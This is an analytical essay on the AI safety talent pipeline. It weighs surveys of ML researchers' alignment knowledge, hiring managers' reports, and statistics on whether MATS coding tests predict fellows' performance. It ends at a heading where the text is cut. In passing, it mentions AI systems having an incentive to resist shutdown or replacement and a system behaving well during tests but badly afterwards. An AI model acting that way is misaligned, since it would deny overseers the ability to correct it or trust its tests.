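Assessing the outreach route requires knowing how much people who already work in machine learning know about alignment. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of them were randomly selected from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five were recommended. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, an early release of 11 of the conversations, describes calls of 40 to 60 minutes, for which participants were paid.

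The invitation looked like any academic survey and did not mention AI safety, which kept sympathisers from dominating the sample. But Gates recalled that the response rate for the conference sample was usually below 5%, and thought this had favoured friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to help, talk about their work or earn the money. Such people may also be more likely than most to agree with an interviewer.

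About three quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates presented them with the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. Opinion was split on both. Some researchers thought that ordinary development would solve the problem, and others that testing would catch any fault before release. A good researcher who relies on testing has understood the argument well enough to disagree with it, but may lack risk context, such as the worry that a capable system could behave well during tests and badly afterwards.

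Gates also asked some interviewees whether they might work on alignment, and 13 of the 55 who answered were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or an incentive. The interested share was probably lower among all interviewees, since Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments. Those who declined mostly had other research priorities, or wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems.

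Five to six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work, though none of that 15% had expressed an interest in alignment research during the interview. The 51% is limited evidence because the interviewees' own interviewer asked the question, it allowed only yes or no, and the answer did not show which way a belief had moved or how far. There was also no comparison group of researchers who had spent the hour talking about something else. Still, it suggests that many capable researchers had never had a serious conversation about the subject.

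The interviews are also evidence against the idea that the best technical people are the least receptive. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments, with a correlation of about 0.37 among 67 people. Those who rejected the arguments had less-cited work on average. Gates examined many such relationships without correcting for multiple comparisons, so either result could be due to chance. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT's release, when many researchers thought general AI was distant or impossible.

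A later survey, Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked about knowledge in more detail. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. Field ran the survey during an AI fellowship in Cambridge, which also supplied most of the ten safety researchers in the sample. Respondents rated their familiarity with four alignment terms and four ordinary machine learning terms. Scalable oversight means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

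| Term | Where it comes from | Knew at least a little about it: all | The same: academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning algorithms | Machine learning | 100% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 98% | 100% |
| AI alignment problem | Alignment | 67% | 70% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 59% | 56% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Machine learning | 57% | 74% |
| Scalable oversight | Alignment | 42% | 37% |
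| Instrumental convergence | Alignment | 37% | 30% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Alignment | 23% | 20% |

Among the experts, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it. The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. Even 37% is low for one of the most basic ideas in the field. Instrumental convergence is more or less why a team would think of testing whether a model resists replacement, as the Anthropic fellows did.

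The survey partly measured vocabulary, though. Four in ten respondents were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for fitting a model so that it makes few errors on its training data, which many of them presumably do every week. And 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, a larger share than knew much about the term for it, so some people evidently knew the idea but not its name. A newcomer like that can learn the terminology in an afternoon, and a manager who hears them misuse it may overestimate the gap.

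Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought such risks were generally overstated. Field argues that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from real disagreement, but the data barely support this. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find the risk implausible have little reason to read about it.

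The survey probably understates the gap, because only about one person in ten replied and people with some interest in AI safety may have been more willing to. The ten safety researchers scored slightly lower than the others on machine-learning terms, particularly Markov random fields. This is the survey's only direct hint of the gap blamed on the community route. Ten people are far too few to settle anything, and knowing about an older family of statistical models is poor evidence of whether someone can train and debug a language model.

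### What persuades them

Field ran a small experiment to test whether short readings could give researchers the risk context they may lack. Respondents rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article on preventing misuse of AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was not statistically significant. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A few minutes of reading may also be too little to change anyone's mind.

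In the 2022 pilot study *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, 28 researchers chosen at random from authors at leading conferences rated eight introductions to AI safety on how much they liked them, how far they agreed and how informative they were. They preferred material by and for machine-learning researchers, and rated a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt highest. The lowest ratings went to an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith, both popular among people already worried about AI risk. The researchers objected to philosophical arguments and speculation, and wanted empirical evidence.

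The details of the ranking are unreliable. Everyone read the pieces in the same order and knew who had written them. The top two scored 5.7 and 5.4 on how much readers liked them, and a commenter calculated that a difference that large would arise by chance about 29% of the time. The broad preference for technical over philosophical material is more believable, because it agrees with what the Gates interviewees asked for.

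Another commenter noticed that the two least popular pieces were perhaps the most direct about extinction. If so, sending engineers the material they like may bring them in without telling them much about why the field exists, while sending the full argument for catastrophe would lose more of them. Recruiters who sensibly choose the first option could produce the gap that people complain about, even in engineers who read everything they were given.

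The claim that people trained in machine learning tend to know little about alignment is fairly well supported, at least up to early 2025, and better supported than the claim about the community route. But the studies describe the pool that outreach draws on, and the people who accept a job or a fellowship are a small and probably unusual part of it. They have normally had to explain their interest to someone. None of the studies measured what these recruits know on their first day or after six months on a safety team.

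### People who fit neither description

Plenty of entrants have both kinds of competence. The September 2025 ARENA report describes a run of applications from undergraduates with unusually strong technical skills and real engagement with AI safety, and the youngest participant was 18. Georgia Tech reports that members of its student group, the AI Safety Initiative, published 13 papers at top conferences such as the International Conference on Learning Representations over two years. The university doesn't say how many students wrote them, and a few doctoral students could account for most of the total. The group has also succeeded in placing members in AI safety roles, but its organisers call 2025-26 an outlier year, so that success may not last.

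Other people don't belong clearly to either route, like the epidemiologists and particle physicists in ARENA's summer cohort. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes a similar mixture in TARA's part-time course, from full-time software engineers to master's students and academics in machine learning. A complaint about "community people" would apply to only some of them.

The mixture is also changing as places become scarcer. ARENA made offers to about 11% of applicants for September 2025, 9% for January 2026 and 5 or 6% for the summer. Junior people have also found it harder to get places earlier in the process. The Chicago organiser thought an impressive first-year student with no research experience now had a fairly low chance of getting into SPAR. Georgia Tech's organisers planned to put more effort into graduate students and less into teaching undergraduates, whom they expected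 to pick up the skills elsewhere.

Well-read beginners who can't code are therefore less likely than before to reach a mentor. They may still be common in introductory courses, which have grown very large, but fellowships and bootcamps now reject most of them. Mentors who formed their opinion of the community route in 2022 or 2023 may be describing people who would not be admitted to these programs today.

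Tighter selection does not necessarily make entrants lopsided, either. The trade-off in the earlier admissions example arose because strength in one skill could make up for weakness in the other. If a programme instead sets a separate minimum for each skill, and the two skills are unrelated among applicants, they stay unrelated among the people it admits. ARENA's selection works at least partly this way, since it includes a separate coding test.

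## What do hiring managers say newcomers lack?

Hiring managers meet recruits from both routes, so they should know what is missing. Three organisations have collected their views since 2024. For MATS, yams and colleagues first conducted 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting between half an hour and two hours. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarises answers from 38 people who run organisations working on advanced AI. John Teichman conducted 23 more interviews for MATS in the last quarter of 2025, and BlueDot Impact spoke to hiring managers at more than ten organisations in 2026. None of the three organisations separated the answers by recruitment route, so the two routes can only be compared indirectly.

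| When | Who answered | What employers found scarce | What they forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists and policy experts | Iterators almost everywhere, Amplifiers at growing organisations | No consistent direction |
| Mid-2025 | 38 heads of organisations | Chiefs of staff, policy experience, Mandarin speakers, Europeans who know the field | None published |
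| Late 2025 | 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders | Senior people to supervise juniors, research taste, experience of production code, judgement of AI-written code, government experience | Connectors worth more within two years, fewer junior technical jobs within two to five |
| 2026 | More than ten hiring managers at organisations with under 50 staff | People who can lead work alone and who care about AI risk | None published |

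### The demand for fast experimenters in 2024

yams and colleagues set out to check a common claim, that the field was mainly short of research leaders. They found it only partly true. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations whose leaders were overstretched, and even there skill with people often mattered more than original insight.

Iterators, the fast experimenters, were most in demand. Safety teams at the largest AI companies ranked them first and Amplifiers, who manage or communicate, second. These teams had a long backlog of experiments, as well as questions nobody had yet turned into experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also put Iterators first, followed by machine-learning engineers. Funders of independent researchers preferred Iterators to Connectors. The exception was organisations with 10 to 30 staff, which ranked Amplifiers above Iterators because they needed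 people to run projects and manage the growing team. Academics mostly wanted Iterators but rated Connectors more highly than the companies did, especially for work that linked today's language models to older ideas in AI.

In the discussion below the report, yams wrote that many interviewees had asked for roughly 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and only one or two Connectors. This is mainly a request for more people. An employer with a backlog would want more Iterators even if every applicant could code well, so strong demand for Iterators is weak evidence that newcomers lack engineering skill.

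One clear warning from the interviews was that nearly every role at the largest companies demanded very strong software development, and that many developers would "risk drowning" in codebases of that size. But this warning applies to developers in general, so a competent engineer from an ordinary company who never joined a student group might struggle there too.

yams and colleagues also judged where employers could find each type. Iterators had almost always proved themselves in another field first, often as productive engineers in industry or universities, though an outsider could still need six months or more of extra training. Connectors were nearly impossible to hire from outside, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing it, in long conversations with others in the field. If this is right, the community route is best at producing the one type that few employers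 wanted, which may explain some of the grumbling about it. These are the team's impressions, however, with no count of where anyone came from.

Too few amplifiers were arriving, yams and colleagues thought, even though the wider economy had plenty of them and organisations could often hire them with little previous exposure to AI safety. Ryan Kidd of MATS has suggested that this is partly because people who care about AI risk generally want to do research themselves rather than manage other people's, as 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* reported in January 2026. He thought that experienced project managers and executive coaches could make excellent research managers without being great researchers. If he is right, the community route is short of managers because its members prefer doing research, and the outreach route is short of them because recruiters have mostly approached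 engineers.

Several growing organisations also told the MATS team that people with strong research vision seemed worse at compromise. Their existing leaders could supply the vision, so they looked for people with good soft skills and some familiarity with AI safety. The pattern may be real, but these employers probably dealt mostly with people who were strong in either vision or compromise. As in the earlier admissions example, that alone could make the two qualities look opposed.

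### The reply from Anthropic

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, disagreed in the comments, saying that the team's most important vacancy was for managers and that its growth would probably stall without them. The team wanted managers who had experience in a research or engineering environment, enjoyed managing people and projects, and were enthusiastic about its research and mission. The role was hard to fill because many people met one of these conditions but few met all of them.

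This was one team's view, but that team had a large share of the jobs in its specialty. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) put the team at 17 people and estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in the subject anywhere.

yams replied that one manager makes room for five to ten Iterators. A new safety team would therefore need one or two Amplifiers for every five to ten Iterators, and many organisations promote managers from within. By this reckoning a manager can be the most valuable next hire for a team while the field as a whole needs far more Iterators. MATS has to decide how many people of each type to train, so the totals matter more to it than they do to a team with one post to fill.

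The commenter's other, stronger objection was that research engineers, who build the systems that large experiments run on, seemed far more important at Anthropic than the report implied. The team had just published a paper on finding interpretable concepts inside one of the company's commercial models, and the commenter said it would have been impossible without engineers solving very hard problems. yams thought research engineers were more or less Iterators with different technical requirements. But someone who runs twenty small experiments a week may be unable to build the infrastructure for one enormous experiment. Grouping them together makes it hard to tell which engineering skills employers were short of.

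Anthropic's interpretability team later had no manager posts open, though it was hiring research engineers and scientists, according to Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, a job notice that was online in January 2026. The company wanted future managers to have at least two to five years of experience leading technical teams, a background in machine learning or a related field, and a passion for making the arrival of advanced AI go well. Some familiarity with interpretability was an advantage but not a requirement. For this post, at least, Anthropic wanted commitment to its mission from the start and was willing to let people learn the subject afterwards.

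### Too few people to supervise juniors

By late 2025 the shortage of supervisors had become the main finding. Teichman interviewed people at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, funders and government bodies for MATS, and he describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, and money doesn't solve this quickly because growing too fast overwhelms an organisation's senior staff. Employers therefore hire only people who need very little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction and contribute immediately. Some larger organisations had enough senior staff to supervise newcomers but were constrained by internal limits on headcount.

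*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from fellowships in 2026. If one manager makes room for five to ten people, as yams suggested, employing them all would take roughly 200 to 500 new managers in a single year. Many graduates will return to a degree or leave the field, but even a quarter as many managers would be hard to find in a field this small. Juniors who can't get a first job also can't become the supervisors the field lacks.

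Teichman thought research taste was perhaps the most essential skill missing from technical candidates, and the hardest to teach. Employers wanted people who could spot a promising question, narrow it to a manageable size and set priorities without constant guidance. This resembles the 2024 complaint about "idea guys" whose ideas were poor. Having research taste also largely means needing little supervision, since a junior researcher without it needs someone else to choose the next experiment.

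Employers also wanted people who could navigate production codebases, the code that runs a company's products. They wanted newcomers to understand existing infrastructure quickly, coordinate with other teams, and judge when a throwaway script is enough and when code has to last. The kind of machine-learning training that bootcamps offer also remained important, so some candidates evidently still lacked the basics.

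Newcomers can hardly practise production work outside a leading AI company. If a team finds a way to make a model refuse dangerous requests more often, engineers must check that the model still follows ordinary instructions, writes good code and gets its facts right before the company can use the method. Teichman reports that production jobs require senior software skills, which people usually acquire over years in industry, and that companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers. Fellows from outside have a better chance of a safety research post if they have strong mission alignment or particular expertise, such as in evaluating language models.

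Newcomers now also need to judge the design of code that AI agents write. Teams increasingly let these agents build whole features. Senior engineers notice and correct poor designs, but junior engineers often accept them, and someone has to rewrite the code later. An ordinary coding test might miss this gap in engineering skill, because a candidate can write a correct short function without being able to tell whether an agent has organised 5,000 lines sensibly.

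Risk context hardly features among the technical gaps. It appears only in Teichman's recommendations, where he suggests that researchers would benefit from a broad view of the field, including which threats are plausible and which research addresses them. If engineers recruited from outside were causing problems because they didn't know why the work matters, hiring managers would probably have complained about it more. Perhaps they don't consider it a serious problem, or perhaps fellowships and employers screen out most candidates without any context before the interview stage.

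The main gap in governance, which is outside alignment research but recruits some of the same people, was knowledge of how government works. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. Teichman spoke to fewer employers in this area. The leaders who answered 80,000 Hours also found policy experience hard to find, though they thought one to three years of it was plenty.

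### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The later MATS interviews support much of what the earlier ones found. Technical organisations still preferred Iterators, and demand for Amplifiers was growing. The shortage of supervisors was already visible in 2024, when yams wrote that each research agenda could probably absorb more than 100 extra Iterators if it had the managers and, to a lesser extent, the money. The commenter from Anthropic seems to have been early in stressing management, although that team later stopped hiring for it.

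Juniors' prospects changed more. In 2024 yams and colleagues thought that even inexperienced Iterators could contribute strongly to teams with a lot of experimental work. By late 2025 employers were turning away people who would need help. A capable but inexperienced programmer who might have found a place on a team in 2024 would have had a harder time eighteen months later with the same skills.

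Opinion on Connectors also shifted. In 2024, few organisations wanted them, and the interviewees disagreed about future needs. In the later round, most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. When a commenter asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked, but that the three types still seemed sound and that the AI companies now wanted something closer to a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with exceptional research taste.

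If the forecast is right, employers will soon want more of the ability that many community recruits hoped to offer in 2024. That may not help those recruits, because the complaint then was about inexperienced people with weak ideas, and an employer looking for a Connector will want good ideas. Some of the apparent change may also reflect who was interviewed, since the 2025 round was smaller and included more governance.

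### A strong record and a reason to care

BlueDot's interviews covered small organisations, which can't match the salaries at large technology companies. Managers there struggled to find people who could take charge of a piece of work and who cared deeply about AI risk. Hardly anyone has five years of direct experience in AI safety, so managers accepted a strong record in similar work elsewhere.

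BlueDot Impact gives composite profiles of the people hiring managers had in mind. An engineer should have shipped good code at a demanding company, make sound design decisions about complex systems, and be able to help junior colleagues with difficult bugs. A research lead should have taken projects from the first question to publication and be a recognised expert. Very few people meet this standard straight after a reading course, but many professionals who have never heard of alignment do. The emphasis on independence agrees with Teichman's findings, and an engineer who can help junior colleagues would also provide some of the missing supervision.

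Employers wanted candidates to care about AI risk, which meant having engaged with the subject seriously enough to explain from their own perspective why the work matters, and ideally having made career decisions that reflect it. This is mostly a test of mission alignment, but passing it requires some knowledge of AI risk. Employers also had a practical reason for it, since people motivated mainly by pay can earn more elsewhere.

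Several leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours said that, except in technical research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, all the AI context they needed to be hired. 80,000 Hours did not explain what more a researcher would need. Presumably a finance manager needs only a rough idea of why the organisation exists, whereas a researcher regularly has to use the arguments for its work to decide what to test.

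These answers suggest that BlueDot's conclusion that context is the biggest barrier applies only to some newcomers. Its managers had trouble finding people who could lead. Context is the remaining obstacle for someone who already has a track record, such as an engineer with ten years at a large company, and BlueDot was writing for such readers. For a student, context may well be the smallest obstacle.

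### Aligned juniors and unaligned seniors

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says the market mostly offers "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". This sounds like the complaint about the two routes, with seniority in place of engineering skill. The remark was about operations staff, but the writer later extends the trade-off between experience and alignment to most types of position. An anonymous grantmaker described the same choice when hiring other grantmakers, who tended to be either inexperienced people who shared the field's values or experienced people from outside. The grantmaker, who had also started the job young, usually preferred to hire the young person and allow time to learn. The review offers no separate evidence that the trade-off holds for alignment researchers.

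Age probably explains much of the resemblance, and it may also explain the supposed gap in engineering skill. According to the review, university groups recruit young people on a large scale, and nothing comparable exists for professionals. A field that recruits this way would end up with many keen juniors and few keen seniors even if its courses taught engineering very well.

The trade-off also depends on who is looking for work. As in the earlier toy model of recruitment, people with both qualities probably have good jobs already, so an advertised post will mainly attract juniors and outsiders. The grantmaker gave the related reason that the field usually loses too much elsewhere when an experienced safety researcher moves into grantmaking.

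The interviews fit the view that newcomers lack seniority better than the view that they lack engineering skill. In both of the most recent rounds, hiring managers put the ability to work without supervision near the top of their lists, and neither round found that people from the community route can't write code. Employers do want senior people to have engineering skill, particularly experience with large systems, but they value research taste and the ability to manage others at least as much. An excellent young programmer lacks these, and an excellent older one who has never done research may lack them too.

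The two explanations predict different outcomes for people who entered through the community several years ago and stayed. If the route itself leaves a gap in engineering skill, they should still be weaker engineers than colleagues of the same age from industry. If the problem is mostly a lack of seniority, they should have caught up by now, provided someone gave them a first job and had time to supervise them.

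## How much weight should mentors' and hiring managers' judgements carry?

Much of the evidence about newcomers' skills comes from people who have supervised them or decided whether to hire them, and these people can make the same claim on very different grounds. A mentor who tells an interviewer that newcomers can't build may mean that two of the three fellows she supervised last summer took a week to find a bug that she would have found in an hour. She may instead be thinking of her own team, which would hire an experienced engineer next if it could. Or she may believe that the whole field is short of engineers, or that reading groups are at fault because they teach people to argue and not to code.

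A mentor's judgement should carry the most weight when it is about her own fellows and team. If she watched her fellows look for a bug, she can hardly be wrong that they were slow, and she probably knows what her team needs, since she plans its work. Her judgement should carry less weight on whether the field is short of engineers, because that depends on teams she has never worked with and applicants she has never met. The same is true if she blames reading groups for the fellows' slowness. She would have to compare reading-group members with people of the same age and training who came by another route, and a mentor who takes three fellows a year won't have met enough of either.

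A single complaint can contain an observation of a person, a hiring preference, a diagnosis of the field or an explanation of a problem's cause, and interview reports tend to mix them. When hiring managers told MATS in late 2025 that junior engineers often accept badly designed code from AI agents, they were probably reporting what they had seen. The wish for 50 more Iterators in 2024 was a hiring preference. The worry about too many inexperienced Connectors was a diagnosis made by yams and colleagues, not by an interviewee.

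### From one team to the whole field

Employers can report what they need now, which may not be what the field needs. The comparison with asking companies how many chief executives they want made this point. Employers' preferences also change quickly. In under two years, Anthropic's interpretability team went from urgently seeking managers to having no management post open. A student who joins a group today will probably apply for jobs in two or three years, when the same employers may want something else.

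Employers who complain about applicants may still fill their posts without much trouble. Andrew Weaver and Paul Osterman (2017), in *Skill Demands and Mismatch in U.S. Manufacturing*, surveyed American factories when talk of a skills gap was common, and looked for vacancies that had stayed open for months. About three quarters of the factories showed no sign of hiring difficulty. Nobody seems to have published similar counts for alignment teams, so it is hard to tell a real shortage from a wish for better applicants at the same pay.

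Employers see only people who have already passed a screen. A manager who mostly interviews MATS fellows knows little about the people behind the roughly 93% of completed applications that MATS turned down in summer 2025. If the interviewees all seem to know the arguments about AI risk, that may be because MATS selected for that knowledge.

Mentors usually choose their own fellows and later rate them. They have reason to rate them generously, since a poor rating also reflects on their choice. Ratings bunch near the top. MATS reported that mentors strongly endorsed 94% of fellows to continue their research after summer 2023, and that the average endorsement after the following winter was 8.1 out of 10. Mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get an offer from an AI lab's safety team, and 16% could found a research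 organisation. The fellows may well have been that good, because MATS was already selective. But when nearly everyone gets a high rating, the ratings can't show much about which skills are missing.

Mentors also disagree about whom they want. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), a recent graduate in mathematics and computer science describes applying to nine streams (MATS's term for mentors or groups of mentors). Eight rejected the applicant and OpenAI's safety team accepted them, although they had no machine-learning experience on their CV and their coding-test score looked low compared with scores others had posted online. Someone who interviewed only the eight might have heard that the applicant lacked engineering skill. This is a single case, but it shows that a mentor's rejection need not mean the applicant lacks something the field needs.

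The organisations that collect mentors' and hiring managers' judgements merge them into a consensus. Anonymity probably made the people who spoke to yams and colleagues franker, but readers cannot tell from the consensus how many interviewees held a view or what their jobs were.

The organisation writing the summary has its own interests. yams and colleagues concluded from the demand for Iterators that MATS should mostly select them, partly because they are comparatively easy to identify, train and place in jobs. BlueDot similarly recommended its own course. These interests can matter even if neither organisation distorted anything, because anyone who summarises 31 long conversations has to decide what to leave out. But yams and colleagues also included a conclusion that doesn't flatter a training programme. They wrote that the necessary skills usually take years to develop, so with a research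 phase of only ten weeks, much depends on picking the right people.

Finally, a few prolific people supply most of the public evidence. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* includes a warning that, outside its section on grantmaking, it relies particularly on Ryan Kidd and MATS. Kidd also edited MATS's 2024 report and advised on the 2025 one, and both Cognitive Revolution and 80,000 Hours have drawn on him. Readers who find the same claim in all these places may think several sources agree, when much of it comes from one well-informed person. The claim that teams are short of people who can lead doesn't depend on MATS alone, because BlueDot's interviews and the comment from Anthropic's interpretability team also support it and are more independent.

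### An unsigned analysis of MATS applicants

Mentors' and hiring managers' judgements are easier to assess alongside evidence those people did not control. The closest thing to such evidence in alignment is a set of 31 short statistical analyses of people who applied to MATS between 2024 and 2026, published on a website separate from MATS's own. It is dated 10 May 2026 and has no named author. Whoever produced it had MATS's internal records, including application scores, mentors' evaluations and grades for research plans. An AI agent probably did at least part of the work, since one note about a faulty application form ends with "Saved to project memory". MATS does not seem to have published a signed version. Its signed retrospectives are the safer source where they cover the same topics, as with the endorsements above.

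The text and the tables sometimes disagree. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* gives a maximum of 25% for a figure that reaches 34% in its table. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists 37 and 58 fellows for two cohorts, but the detailed analysis has 57 and 67. These discrepancies don't change the general picture, but they are a reason to prefer the tables and not to trust second decimals. The records are private, so nobody outside MATS can rerun the calculations.

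Screening affects which applicants mentors meet. MATS asked applicants for summer 2026 to rank a list of AI risks, and scored how closely each answer matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* splits about 2,200 applicants into fifths by this score. In the top fifth, 15.1% were shortlisted by at least one stream, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. Much of the difference arose because low scorers' applications rarely reached a mentor. Mentors therefore mostly met people who already saw the risks roughly as MATS does, which may be why hiring managers hardly mentioned risk context as a technical gap. The score is a crude measure of risk context, though, since a well-read applicant could disagree with the reference order.

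### Coding scores, admission and ratings

For several cohorts, MATS gave applicants a standard coding test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with whether they were admitted and, for those who were, how mentors rated their work.

The usual measure of how well a score separates two groups is the AUC ("area under the curve"). Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. For the mentors' ratings, MATS used a rank correlation, which compares the order of fellows on the test with their order in the mentors' marks. It runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (identical orders).

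| Cohort | Applicants with a coding score | Of whom admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and a rating | Rank correlation with rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024-25 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| Winter 2026 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

The test clearly predicted admission, but this is partly circular because reviewers could see the score when they chose whom to admit. MATS also gave a zero to applicants it caught cheating, which may have made the test look better at separating admitted from rejected applicants than it was.

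Better coders did not appear to get higher ratings from mentors. With so few fellows, chance could easily have produced any of the three correlations. The true correlation for winter 2024-25 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.36 to +0.16. Combining the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a range of roughly −0.23 to +0.05. The comparison also leaves out the quarter to a third of rated fellows who had no coding score.

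The rating in the table is an average of four marks, which are more interesting separately. The last column is the average over the three cohorts, weighted by number of fellows.

| Mentors' mark for | Winter 2024-25 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain skill | −0.06 | −0.12 | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Research execution | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Knowledge of AI safety | −0.18 | −0.33 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
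| Mission alignment | −0.29 | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.25 |

MATS calls these correlations small and inconsistent. That is fair for the first three rows, but the correlation with mission alignment was negative every time, and an average of −0.25 over 198 fellows is unlikely to be chance. The best coders seemed to their mentors to care less about the mission and perhaps to know less about it, which is consistent with the complaint about the outreach route.

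The first two rows cast some doubt on a belief that MATS held in 2024. yams and colleagues thought Iterators were easy to spot, and wrote that if two applicants got the same score on this test, the faster one was the stronger Iterator. The 2026 analysis covers scores but not speed, so it doesn't test exactly that claim. Still, research execution is the closest of the four marks to what an Iterator does, and higher scorers did not get better marks for it.

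The analysis ends with advice to drop the coding test or give it less weight. MATS still uses some coding tests. The autumn 2026 fellow took one on evaluating language model output that lasted about an hour and a half, and MATS tells applicants to allow three to five hours for the coding assessment in its test for experimental work.

### How selection weakens a correlation

One defence of the coding test is that MATS could observe later performance only among people it had admitted, most of whom had done well on the test. This kind of range restriction also affected MATS's combined score for experimental applicants. According to MATS's summary, that score separated the people whom mentors shortlisted from the rest with an AUC of 0.82 in the whole pool, but only 0.68 among those who had reached the mentors' stage. Some of that drop was automatic because MATS had used the same score to decide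 who reached that stage.

Statisticians have a standard correction. If r is the correlation among the people observed, and u is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those observed, the estimate for all applicants is

r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a result to which this correction can be applied. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream for summer 2026 and designed their own five-hour research engineering test, which 87 applicants completed. The applicants' scores correlated at +0.15 with their scores on MATS's coding test, which was a different version by then. All 87 had already passed several screens. If those screens had halved the spread of coding scores, u would be 2 and the corrected correlation would be 0.15 × 2 / √(1 + 0.0225 × 3), or about 0.29. This would make the coding test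 moderately useful. However, MATS has not published the actual spread, and the correction also increases the uncertainty, so the original range of −0.08 to +0.36 becomes −0.16 to +0.62.

Range restriction can hide a positive link, but it can't make it negative. If each extra ten points on the test go with slightly better work on average, that remains true after the low scorers are removed. The people who remain just differ less in score, so luck and other skills account for more of the differences in their work. In the formula, u and the square root are always positive, so the corrected correlation has the same sign as the observed one.

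This limits the defence. The three cohorts' combined data were compatible with a correlation of at most about +0.05 between coding score and mentors' rating. Even if selection had halved the spread of coding scores, correcting for that would raise the correlation to only +0.10. If MATS had chosen fellows on the coding test alone, the test would have been nearly useless for predicting mentors' later ratings.

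### How selection can reverse one

But MATS chose on several traits at once, which can reverse the sign. In the earlier admissions example, a programme admits the 10% of applicants with the highest total of two unrelated scores. Let those scores be engineering skill, X, and everything else that mentors value, such as motivation and research taste, Z. Suppose, with invented weights, that a fellow's later performance P is 0.3X + 0.6Z plus luck, scaled so that P has variance 1 among applicants.

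1. Among all applicants, X and P have a correlation of 0.30, so a test of X would be worth having.
2. Among those admitted, X and Z each have variance 0.585, and their covariance is −0.416, as before.
3. The covariance of X and P is therefore 0.3 × 0.585 − 0.6 × 0.416, or about −0.074.
4. P now has variance 0.664, which makes the correlation −0.074 / √(0.585 × 0.664), or about −0.12.

In this example, a good coder could get in with less of everything else, even though everything else matters more. If the programme had admitted the top 10% on X alone, the correlation would have fallen from 0.30 to 0.13 but stayed positive. The example's correlation of −0.12 is close to what MATS found in two of its three cohorts. Since I chose the weights, this proves nothing about MATS, but it shows that a useful coding test could have produced those figures.

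The negative link with mission alignment could come from the same trade-off. But it fits the complaint about outreach equally well, because a group of strong engineers with little interest in AI risk would produce the same figures, and MATS did not separate fellows by how they came to the field. The test may also measure something that matters little in a few months of research. None of the four marks was specifically for engineering skill, so a mentor who thought a fellow was a weak engineer had no obvious place to record it.

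MATS could settle part of this with data it already has. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* covers 791 applicants for experimental work who reached the mentors' stage in summer 2026. All of them had a score for how they ranked the risks, and 676 also had a coding score. MATS could publish the correlation between the two scores, ideally including applicants who did not pass earlier stages.

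### One impression or four

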